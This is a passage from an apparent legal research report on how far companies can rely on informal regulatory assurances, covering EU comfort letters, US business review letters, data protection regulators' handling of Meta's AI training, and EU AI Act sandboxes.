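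These letters gave companies weak protection against challenges from anyone other than the Commission. Guerlain and other French perfume makers sold only through selected shops, and the Commission had closed its files on them by letter. French prosecutors charged them with refusing to sell to other shops, an offence under French law, and shopkeepers claimed damages. The European Court of Justice held that the letters were not formal decisions, so a national court could find that the agreements broke EU law, though it could consider the Commission's opinion as one factor. France could also apply its own ban on refusing to sell.

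The European Court of Justice ruled the same way on the letters that day in a Dutch dispute, *Sa Lancome And Cosparfrance Nederland Bv v Etos Bv* (1980). It added that a comfort letter ended the provisional validity that older agreements had held since they were notified. A perfume maker could therefore be worse off in a national court after receiving a comfort letter than before.

### When the Commission could reopen a case

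Schöller, a German ice-cream maker, required shops to buy their individually wrapped ice creams only from it. In September 1985 the Commission wrote that these agreements were compatible with the competition rules, because none would tie a shop for more than two years and rivals could still reach retailers. It reserved the right to reopen the case after "any appreciable change" in the law or facts behind its assessment.

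Six years later, Mars complained that Schöller's agreements and those of a competitor, Langnese-Iglo, were keeping its ice creams out of German shops. In December 1992 the Commission decided that Schöller's agreements broke EU law, refused an exemption and ordered the company to tell retailers that the agreements were void. It also barred Schöller from making new ones for five years. In *Schöller Lebensmittel GmbH & Co. KG v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission could reopen the case but found that it had no power to ban future agreements.

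The companion case, *Langnese-Iglo v Commission* (1998), went further. The European Court of Justice held that once the Commission reopens a matter, it can use facts that existed when it sent the letter but that it learned of only later. A comfort letter's reliability therefore depended on the information behind it, and a competitor could supply what the applicant had left out. The Commission did have a duty to give reasons for reopening a complaint, which the Court of First Instance addressed in *Case T-241/97* (2000). That court also treated a comfort letter from a member of staff as something a firm could challenge in court.

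### Guidance letters since 2004

The EU abolished notification in 2004. Firms now assess their own agreements, and an agreement that meets the conditions for exemption is valid without approval. The Commission kept the power to formally declare an agreement lawful but apparently has never used it, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). It also offered informal guidance on novel questions, but the terms were so strict that it never gave any, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Regulator Withdraws Antitrust COVID Temporary Framework* (2022). During the Covid-19 pandemic it wrote a couple of comfort letters outside that procedure, which seems to have persuaded it to relax the terms.

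The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) sets out the current system. An applicant must show that existing law does not answer its question and that a public answer would be useful. The Commission considers, among other things, the size of the investment and whether the project serves its own priorities or the EU's interest. It does not answer hypothetical questions, and the applicant's plans must be well advanced. Nobody has a right to a letter. If an applicant withdraws its request, the Commission keeps the information and can use it to open a case.

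The Commission promises that "in principle" it will not fine applicants for what they do in good-faith reliance on a letter. It can still investigate the agreement later, and can revise its view because of a complaint, a new judgment or a change in its own policy. The promise therefore protects past conduct better than future plans, much like the FCA's. It covers only applicants, who cannot claim good faith once the facts have materially changed.

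The Commission adds in a footnote that it need not revoke a letter before investigating and fining an applicant. This is hard to reconcile with the promise unless the footnote concerns applicants who gave wrong information or whose circumstances have changed, which is probably how a court would read it. An applicant that had disclosed everything and whose circumstances had not changed would have a strong claim to a legitimate expectation, although the Commission would point to the words "in principle". A firm that relies only on its own lawyers is in a much weaker position, since the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that mistaken legal advice does not excuse a firm from a fine.

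Ünekbas (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, was sceptical of the new notice, and the Commission issued nothing under it for nearly three years. The first two letters came on 9 July 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*, 2025). One concerned a plan to cut carbon emissions in ports, and the other a group of companies that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to mobile communications patents used in cars. Noerr's *Update on Licensing Negotiation Groups* (2025) lists BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp as the group's founders and reports that Germany's competition authority had said a year earlier that it would tolerate the group.

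Both schemes were open and voluntary, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*, and both involved buying from or negotiating with suppliers. Bristows' *Some comfort at last* points out that the comfort in the car case was conditional. The headline of ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) called the letter "officially policy-driven competition (non)-enforcement". The criticism is partly fair, because the Commission considers its own priorities when deciding whom to advise. This could help AI developers if the Commission decided that cooperation on safety was a priority.

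Britain's CMA makes a comparable promise for environmental agreements. In its 2023 Green Agreements Guidance, it invites firms to discuss planned agreements with it. If it raises no concerns, or the firms address the ones it raises, it does not expect to take enforcement action. If it later concludes that the agreement was illegal, it will not fine firms that did not withhold relevant information. The guidance covers environmental aims such as cutting emissions but not other social goals, so developers could not use it for an agreement about AI safety. It shows that a regulator can make a clear promise about fines and still keep its power to stop an agreement that proves harmful.

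### Business review letters in the United States

Under the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), a firm can describe a proposed arrangement and ask whether the Antitrust Division intends to challenge it. The procedure grew out of "railroad releases", in which the Division agreed not to bring criminal cases. The Department says it has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, so it states only its enforcement intentions as of the date of the letter.

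The applicant must disclose everything relevant, including oral side agreements, and the Division may investigate for itself. Only firms that join the request can rely on the answer. The Division gives no oral clearances, so firms cannot rely on an official's approving remark in a meeting. Even after sending a favourable letter, the Division remains "completely free" to sue if it later believes the public interest requires it.

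In practice the letters have been safer to rely on than that sounds. The Division says it has never brought a criminal case against a firm that made full disclosure and received a favourable letter, and the Department's introduction to the procedure, reproduced in Patently-O (2013), repeats this. The protection rests on habit, like the protection Ray's officials described, and has the same limits. The Division claims no such record for civil cases, and its restraint does not stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

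A programme can also stop. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, nine of them in 2020 as companies dealt with the pandemic. The programme then went unused until 8 July 2026, when Dina Kallay, a senior Division official, issued an "open invitation" to apply. By then the government had withdrawn its older guidance on information sharing and on collaboration between competitors, so companies had little other guidance. The Division used to take three to six months to reply, and with fewer staff it may now take longer.

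### The IEEE letter

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Companies whose patents are essential to a standard may promise to license them on reasonable terms, and in 2014 the IEEE proposed to define that promise. Patent owners that made it would mostly lose the right to seek a court order stopping a manufacturer from using their technology. The change favoured device makers over patent owners, and some critics said the manufacturers had captured the process. The IEEE's governors approved it by nine votes to three, on condition that the Justice Department wrote a favourable letter.

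In February 2015 the U.S. Department of Justice replied that it had "no present intention" to take action against the IEEE's policy. It thought the policy could make licensing clearer and that its benefits probably outweighed any harm, but said it was not the Department's role to judge whether the policy was right for the IEEE.

By 2020 President Trump had appointed a new head of the Antitrust Division, Makan Delrahim, who thought antitrust enforcers had worried too much about patent owners overcharging and too little about manufacturers refusing to pay. Delrahim (2020) wrote to the IEEE to "supplement" the earlier letter. He complained that people were treating the earlier letter as an endorsement, and noted that South Korea's competition authority had cited it in a decision against the patent owner Qualcomm. He called that letter's analysis outdated, said his own would govern wherever the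 two differed, and urged the IEEE to consider changing its policy.

The Division had never updated a business review letter before, and the episode raised questions about the whole procedure, as Law360 (2021) reported. In April 2021, under President Biden, the Department reversed itself again, reinstating the original letter and reclassifying Delrahim's as advocacy, according to MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021).

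The IEEE received three answers to the same question in just over six years. Nobody sued it, and Delrahim did not threaten to. But its members wanted to know whether a policy they expected to use for years was legally safe, and the answer came to depend partly on who had won the last election. An agreement on AI safety would be at least as exposed to politics.

### Who has asked for comfort on AI safety

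On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. He wanted the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption.

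Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His remark is informal guidance that binds nobody, but companies would be unwise to ignore it. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

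On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs see the statement as an early step towards collusion, but the signatories were explaining why they wanted the government to support a global slowdown. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, and public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of one.

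Antitrust specialists mostly seem to prefer letters to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about cooperation on safety, and the most common answer was that no exemption was needed but guidance would help. Two suggested business review letters, and one of them stressed that replies would have to be prompt. The panel was small and chosen by a business lobby, so its answers are better evidence of which arguments are current than of how common they are. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection.

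### What a letter could cover

Sharing test results is the easier case. Developers could ask to exchange testing methods, evidence of dangerous capabilities and accident reports, but not information about prices, customers or release dates. An independent body could collect the results and remove commercially sensitive details. The main competition worry is that detailed results would reveal what a rival is about to release, and a letter could address this with conditions. Developers might also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which firms that register a joint research venture face actual rather than triple damages in private lawsuits.

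An agreement to pause is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to remove the competitive pressure that antitrust law protects. The research statute would help little, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. American courts have also been unreceptive to safety arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. One of the Chamber's experts cited that decision when warning antitrust agencies not to trade competition off against other public benefits.

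Much would depend on how the developers framed the pause. A promise not to release any model that fails a specified test resembles a product standard, and a lawyer could argue that it gives customers a better product. But a promise to train models more slowly resembles a limit on output. In either case, the Division would need to know what triggers the pause, who decides when it ends and how long it can last, so a request for approval of "safety coordination" in general would fail.

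European law leaves somewhat more room for this argument. In *Schöller* the judges said that an agreement qualifies for exemption only if it has objective advantages for the public that make up for the harm to competition. Developers could argue that preventing a serious accident is such an advantage, though they would also have to show that a less restrictive agreement could not achieve it. The question is plainly novel, as the Commission's notice requires.

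The most serious objection is that established companies could use safety to keep out competitors. Another of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and Delrahim mentions two examples in his letter to the IEEE. In one, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards body's meeting to vote down plastic conduit. In the other, people acting for an engineering society discouraged customers from buying a company's boiler safety device by misleadingly suggesting it did not meet the society's standard. Leading AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on tests that only they can afford, or on a pause that begins just after their own models go on sale.

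A letter has some advantages over a private understanding. The request and reply normally become public, and excluded companies can object. The authority can also insist on changes to how the group makes decisions. During a Justice Department investigation, the mobile operators' trade association agreed that new standards would need separate majorities of operators and of other members. An AI safety group could likewise give smaller developers and independent researchers a vote. That would make it harder for the largest companies to write the rules for themselves, but could make a pause harder to agree on.

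Even a favourable letter would leave the subscribers free to sue, and it would not help the test-case developer show that its safety tests were good enough. If the developer shared those tests with rivals under a business review letter, the Division would have considered only whether the exchange harmed competition. The Division would also keep the documents and reserves the right to use them "for all governmental purposes", so anything in them that cast doubt on the model's safety could reach other parts of the government.

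## Informal steers from data protection regulators

Data protection regulators often ask AI developers for changes, watch them make the changes, and let the product go ahead without saying whether it is legal. This gives a developer less assurance than a comfort letter, which tells a firm that an authority sees no reason to act on the facts it has been given. Regulators in Britain and Ireland both handled Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI models this way.

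### Meta and the ICO

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, requires a company to have a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which applies if the company has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object, but the company doesn't need their agreement first. Developers prefer this basis for training AI because most users would probably never take the time to consent.

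In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on British users' posts. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) describes the pause as a response to a request from the ICO. The ICO had not issued an order or found that Meta had broken the law, so Meta had nothing to appeal. Over the summer Meta made its objection form simpler and easier to find, and gave people longer to use it.

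On 13 September Meta announced that it would go ahead. Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) welcomed "the ICO's guidance supporting Meta's implementation of the legal basis of 'Legitimate Interests'". In a statement the same day, the ICO (2024) listed the changes, promised to monitor what happened next, and added that it "has not provided regulatory approval for the processing". Meta was responsible for complying and for being able to prove it.

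The two statements are compatible if read very literally, because Meta went on to say only that legitimate interests "can be" a valid basis for this kind of training, which is a point about the law in general. But most readers would have taken Meta to mean that the regulator supported its plan.

Others paid little attention to the ICO's denial that it had given Meta approval. A lawyer at Ropes & Gray thought it was reasonable to assume that the ICO had "tacitly accepted the legality of these practices". techUK, the technology industry's trade body, praised regulators for "providing clear reassurances where requested" in its *Statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on Generative AI training* (2024). Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, had asked the ICO for a binding order against training without opt-in consent. In *ICO fails UK Meta users*, it complained that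 the ICO had let Meta proceed, regardless of what the ICO said about approval. The ICO repeated that it had not given approval in its *Response to Open Rights Group 25 September 2024* (2024).

The ICO may have told Meta more in private. When someone requested its correspondence and meeting minutes under freedom of information law, the ICO (2024) refused, arguing that companies would be less candid if it routinely released such material and that it can be a crime for its staff to disclose a company's confidential information without authority. The ICO had already released letters questioning OpenAI and Google about their use of personal data, but it had no such letter to Meta because Meta had contacted it first.

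If Meta could rely only on the ICO's public statement, it could hardly claim a legitimate expectation that the ICO would treat the training as lawful, because the ICO had expressly declined to give that assurance. Meta would have a better argument against a large fine for the first months of training, because the ICO had known the plan, asked for changes and watched Meta start. The ICO could still order Meta to stop, but to justify such a fine it would need to explain what it had learned since.

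### The ten developers

The ICO later did something similar with most of the large AI companies. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large models that many AI products are built on. According to Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, it picked 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

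Many of the changes are to companies' documents. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it handles their data at each stage of building a model, and that Apple agreed to add details of its safety measures and filters to its legal assessment. Companies also promised stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. These are improvements, but companies can make them and still train on much the same data as before.

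The ICO also published what it expects of developers. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a developer that trains on personal data must identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. These expectations are guidance, and mostly restate duties that the UK GDPR already imposes.

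The ICO is also writing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will carry more weight because, under the Data Protection Act 2018, the courts and the regulator must take a relevant code into account. A developer that followed it could therefore insist that a judge consider it, but would not be immune. In its plan for ministers, the ICO (2026) named the code and guidance on AI agents as priorities for 2026/27.

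In the October announcement, the ICO acknowledged that the way developers now train foundation models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. The ICO is mostly negotiating for now, and according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), it expects industry, regulators and government to solve the problem together.

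That gives developers a de facto safe harbour, which lasts only while the regulator chooses not to act. The ICO has warned that it will intervene where firms "proceed without adequate safeguards". Either side in a dispute could also use the ICO's admission. A developer could argue that it should not be penalised heavily for a problem the whole industry shares and the regulator knew about. The ICO could reply that, after October 2026, no developer could claim to have thought the law clearly supported it.

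### The European Data Protection Board

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and tries to make them apply the GDPR consistently. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it adopted a general opinion on AI models, which accepted that developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests but did not assess any particular company. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, applies the opinion's three conditions for relying on legitimate interests to collecting training data from the internet. Developers can improve their position with safeguards, for example by leaving out websites whose operators clearly object to scraping.

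The ICO takes a similar position. It also accepts legitimate interests in principle, and since its consultation on generative AI it has expected developers to show that they need to scrape the web when they might license data instead. Alex Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, finds that the two sets of guidance broadly align but differ in their practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat sensitive data.

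Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, is the hardest problem for both. The GDPR bans its use without an Article 9 condition, and none of those conditions fits AI training well. Yet anyone who scrapes a large part of the web will collect some of this information. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that the EDPB has borrowed an answer from a court case about search engines. Collecting sensitive data may fall outside the ban if:

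- the activity resembles that of a search engine
- the developer did not intend to collect such data
- it was genuinely difficult to tell in advance that it would
- the developer takes measures to stop the data spreading.

A developer may struggle to meet the first condition, because training a model is not much like indexing web pages. The EDPB would decide case by case, so even final guidelines would leave a lot of doubt.

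The ICO is not a member of the EDPB, and neither has to follow the other, so satisfying the ICO did not help Meta in the EU. Meta started training on British users' posts months before it could train on those of EU users. National authorities in the EU have less freedom, because if one departs from an EDPB opinion, any other authority concerned can ask the EDPB for a binding decision.

### Facebook's advertising

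Companies with their main EU base in Ireland, including Meta, deal mostly with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), their "lead" authority for cross-border data processing. Before deciding a case, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities affected. If they object and the DPC does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute, and the DPC's final decision must follow the EDPB's ruling. A long dispute over Facebook's advertising shows that the DPC's own opinion may then carry little weight.

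Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Facebook had relied on consent for much of what it did with personal data. The new law made valid consent harder to obtain. Facebook changed its terms so that personalised advertising became part of the service it owed users under a contract, and then argued that it needed their data to perform that contract. On the day the law took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed a complaint that said the new terms forced people to consent.

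noyb later alleged that Facebook had worked out this change with the DPC in ten confidential meetings before the law took effect. The DPC regards contact with companies as an ordinary part of supervision and has rejected the claim that it approved the scheme. Because the meetings were confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell which account is closer to the truth. There may have been no approval at all, only officials who listened to the plan and did not object.

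In a draft decision of October 2021, the DPC found that the GDPR did not in principle prevent Facebook from relying on a contract for personalised advertising. It criticised Facebook only for explaining this badly, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. The draft favoured Facebook on the main question and was much more formal than anything said in a meeting.

Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled the DPC. It held that Facebook did not need to target advertising to provide a social network, and it required much higher fines. In January 2023 the DPC announced penalties of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and ordered Meta to make its processing comply within three months. Meta complained of a lack of regulatory clarity and said it would appeal.

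Some of the increase was unrelated to the disputed advice. Only €60 million of Facebook's fine was for lacking a valid legal basis, and the rest was for poor transparency, which the DPC had criticised all along. But the DPC would not have imposed the €60 million if it had decided alone. Facebook also had reason to doubt the DPC's view from 2019, when the EDPB published general guidelines saying companies usually cannot rely on a contract for behavioural advertising.

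A claim of legitimate expectation would have been difficult even if noyb's account is right. EU courts protect only expectations based on precise assurances from an authority with the power to give them, and they do not protect an expectation that an authority will allow a breach of EU law. Once the EDPB had decided that Facebook's legal basis was invalid, a contrary assurance from the Irish regulator could not have changed that.

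Authorities can also act without waiting for the lead regulator. In July 2023 Norway's authority used an urgent procedure to ban Meta's behavioural advertising in Norway for up to three months. That October the EDPB told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The DPC separately challenged the EDPB's power to make it investigate Meta further, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

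### The Cologne ruling

The DPC was more careful about AI training. In June 2024 it asked Meta not to train on Europeans' public posts until further notice, as the ICO had in Britain. It then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models so that authorities across Europe would take the same approach, according to RPC's *Developing responsible GenAI*. This reduced the risk that other authorities would overrule it again.

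Meta announced in April 2025 that it would begin training. It claimed that the EDPB's opinion had affirmed that its original approach was legal, but the opinion was general and the EDPB had not ruled on Meta's plans. On 21 May the DPC described the changes Meta had made on its recommendation, including clearer notices, an easier objection form and better measures to remove identifying details. It required Meta to report in October on how well the changes were working. As in Britain, the regulator neither approved the training nor tried to stop it.

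A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. It argued that Meta did not need all this data and that users had not agreed to its use. The EU's highest court had held in 2023 that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent, so noyb, which was threatening its own lawsuit, thought it absurd to let Meta rely on them to train an AI model on the same people's data.

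The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building AI and no equally effective way to do it with less data. Meta planned to use only public posts from adults, and users could object or make their posts private. The judges did not think that the ban on using sensitive data prevented the training. But the ruling was provisional and followed a summary examination, so it did not settle whether the training was lawful.

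The judges noted that their assessment matched that of the DPC, which had taken no action against Meta and had announced that it would monitor the training. They reached their own conclusion first and used the DPC's position to support it. The DPC had not said that the training was lawful, but the court inferred a favourable view partly because the DPC had let Meta proceed. A court may therefore give some weight to a regulator's inaction even when the regulator wants to stay neutral.

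The ruling did not bind data protection authorities, and Hamburg's had already begun an urgent procedure against Meta. It dropped the case a few days later, preferring a common European approach to a separate German one. The Hamburg authority was legally free to disagree with the Irish regulator, the lead authority, at least for three months. But once the Irish regulator and a court had let the training go ahead, Hamburg probably thought a temporary ban in one country would achieve too little to justify the effort.

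### When the DPC says no

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) routinely deals with AI products informally. It discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, and most of these discussions ended in recommendations, according to its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The DPC compares the system to a sandbox in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, usually before they start using personal data, and the process is separate from formal inquiries. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency was by far the most common problem and came up in 72 per cent of the supervisors' decisions.

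The DPC can be much blunter when it disapproves. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages their AI agents could access in users' email and messaging accounts. It said that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR" and that the companies had promised not to do it. One reason for its objection was that the people who write to a user have usually not agreed to anything and may not know an agent is reading their messages.

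This is clearer than anything the DPC or the ICO had said in public in Meta's favour, probably because a regulator takes little risk in warning a company off, whereas an approval can embarrass it later. Informal approval is usually too vague to protect a developer. Ignoring an informal warning, however, could make a fine larger, because the warning is good evidence that the company knew it was doing something wrong.

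### Sandboxes and prior consultation

In Britain, a developer that wants firmer assurance can apply to the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox, in which ICO staff work with a firm on a new product. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the ICO is encouraging developers of AI agents to use it. While a firm is in the sandbox, the ICO undertakes that an accidental breach caused by developing the product will not immediately lead to enforcement. At the end, the firm can receive a "statement of regulatory comfort", in which the ICO says that, on the information it was given, it saw no sign that the product would break data protection law.

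The ICO's sandbox statement goes further than the Hub advice, because the ICO has spent months with the product and gives an overall view. But it covers only what the ICO noticed and doesn't certify compliance. A firm may also get an answer it does not like. Meta brought Privacy Preserving Attribution, a system meant to measure the effect of advertisements without tracking individuals, into the sandbox. The ICO concluded that Meta would still need users' consent. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Meta questions UK ICO's stance after cookie-alternative analysis* that Meta complained that a sandbox should promote innovation as well as give compliance advice.

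A company that plans something risky with personal data must first assess the risks. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite safeguards, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts, a procedure called prior consultation. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or up to 14 in complicated cases, and it can also use its formal powers, including a ban.

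Prior consultation produces a proper record because the company must submit its risk assessment and explain its safeguards. Its main weakness is that the regulator only has to reply if it sees a problem, and the GDPR's preamble makes clear that silence does not prevent it from intervening later. Companies also have good reason to avoid the procedure, since they must begin by telling the regulator that they cannot reduce the risk themselves, and most would rather conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

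Either procedure would have left a better record than an emailed comment that some tests "look sufficient", though neither would have established whether the test-case developer's model was safe in general. The developer would have had to describe the model and its risks in detail. A court could then have seen exactly what the regulator knew, and that nobody had told it about the retraining or the new tools.

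## Guidance under the EU AI Act

A firm in the ICO's sandbox is safe from immediate enforcement only because the ICO has undertaken to refrain from it. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar protection law. If a company tests a product in an official sandbox and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, regulators may not fine it for breaking the Act. This safe harbour is like those in the US lending laws, but it does little for frontier developers, who have mostly had to rely on guidelines, a voluntary code and a temporary promise of leniency.

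### The ban on fines

Article 57 of the Act requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, or to join another country's. Companies use a sandbox to develop and test an AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market, following a plan agreed with the authority. Article 57(12) protects a company from fines only if it keeps to its plan, observes the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reprints this provision as amended in 2026.

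| What a participant might face | Does Article 57(12) prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A fine under the AI Act | Yes, if the company met all the conditions |
| A fine under another law, such as the GDPR | Only if the authority for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance |
| A finding that it broke the law | No |
| An order to reduce a risk or stop testing | No |
| A claim for damages from someone the experiment harmed | No |

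In one respect this is more generous than the American reliance defences. An employer using the US wage defence must identify an official statement or practice it relied on. A sandbox participant apparently only has to show that it behaved properly, so it might avoid a fine even for breaking a rule that nobody in the sandbox had mentioned.

The protection under other laws is narrower. A company could follow all the advice it received about the AI Act and still face a GDPR fine if the data protection authority had taken no part. This should be rare, because national authorities must involve their data protection colleagues when a system uses personal data. If one country's data protection authority did take part, it is less clear whether another country's would also lose its power to fine. Read literally, the ban covers every fine "regarding that law", whoever imposes it. But the authorities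 that overruled Ireland on Facebook's advertising would probably not accept that another regulator's advice bound them.

Legislators also left it unclear when the protection ends. The conditions all concern conduct in the sandbox, and only "prospective providers" have to meet them, so the natural reading is that the protection covers only breaches during the test. A company that later sells the product exactly as the authority advised would have to argue that it had a legitimate expectation.

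The EU AI Act can protect companies in a regulatory sandbox from fines, even though the rules they might break mostly apply to products on the market. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, concludes that the relevant rules do apply inside a sandbox, since otherwise nobody would need this protection. The authorities are supposed to use whatever discretion they have to support innovation, but Ahern warns that this guarantees nothing. She suggests that the Commission could require participants to carry insurance for the people their tests might harm.

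### What an exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. On request, it also confirms in writing which activities the company completed successfully. The company can show these documents to market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and to notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. These bodies and authorities must take the documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up their checks "to a reasonable extent".

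A notified body would therefore break the Act by refusing to read the report, but not by reading it and disagreeing. A company gets more from following a harmonised standard, an officially recognised technical specification, because the authorities must then presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Ahern reports a proposal to give exit reports the same effect, so that companies do not have to prove compliance twice. Others worry that sandboxes already give the public a false impression of safety. The proposal would also create a conflict of interest, since an authority that had spent months advising a company would in effect be certifying its own advice.

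Under these rules, the Commission is more likely to learn of bad test results than good ones. It can see an exit report only if the company agrees, and the report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. But an authority that suspends a test because the risks cannot be made acceptable must inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models. A company that suspects its product has serious problems may therefore prefer to pay for private testing.

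### Late sandboxes and unfinished rules

National sandboxes were supposed to be running by 2 August 2026, a deadline many governments would have missed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed it to 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

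The Commission must also adopt an implementing act, a set of detailed common rules for sandboxes. These rules directly affect the ban on fines because they cover the terms participants must observe. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for EU institutions, was still sending comments in March. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission had not adopted the rules by the spring. In July, legislators added the governance of sandboxes to the subjects the Commission had to cover.

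Companies should not rely on the draft in the meantime, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) warns on its cover that the views in it "may not in any circumstances be regarded as stating an official position". National authorities can also give advice outside a sandbox, and the Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk, but the sandbox ban on fines does not cover guidance from either. The Service Desk notes that its summaries, including the one in the European Commission's *Article 58*, are not legally binding.

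### Choosing the easiest sandbox

Ahern worries most about "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies pick the country whose officials seem least demanding. Governments want to attract AI businesses, and the Act gives them wide freedom to staff and run their sandboxes as they choose. Officials who depend on companies to explain the technology may also come to share the companies' views. She points to differences in how countries enforce the GDPR as a warning.

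Under Article 58, the Commission's rules must ensure that every EU country recognises participation in a sandbox and gives it the same legal effect. Ahern considers common guidance important for preventing fragmentation. But if some authorities scrutinise products less carefully than others, equal recognition could encourage developers to choose a lenient sandbox, since taking part in it would have the same legal effect as taking part in a strict one. It is therefore important for the Commission to set minimum standards for the testing.

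Forum shopping between sandboxes is so far a prediction. When Ahern reviewed countries' preparations in mid-2025, only Spain had a sandbox running under the Act, so companies could hardly shop around. Spain had chosen 12 projects, including a credit-scoring tool and a facial recognition system, from 44 applications. The exit report is also a limited reward, because it does not certify a product. Protection from fines is more valuable, and a company could improve its chances of keeping it by choosing an authority that gives undemanding guidance.

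### Whether a frontier model can enter

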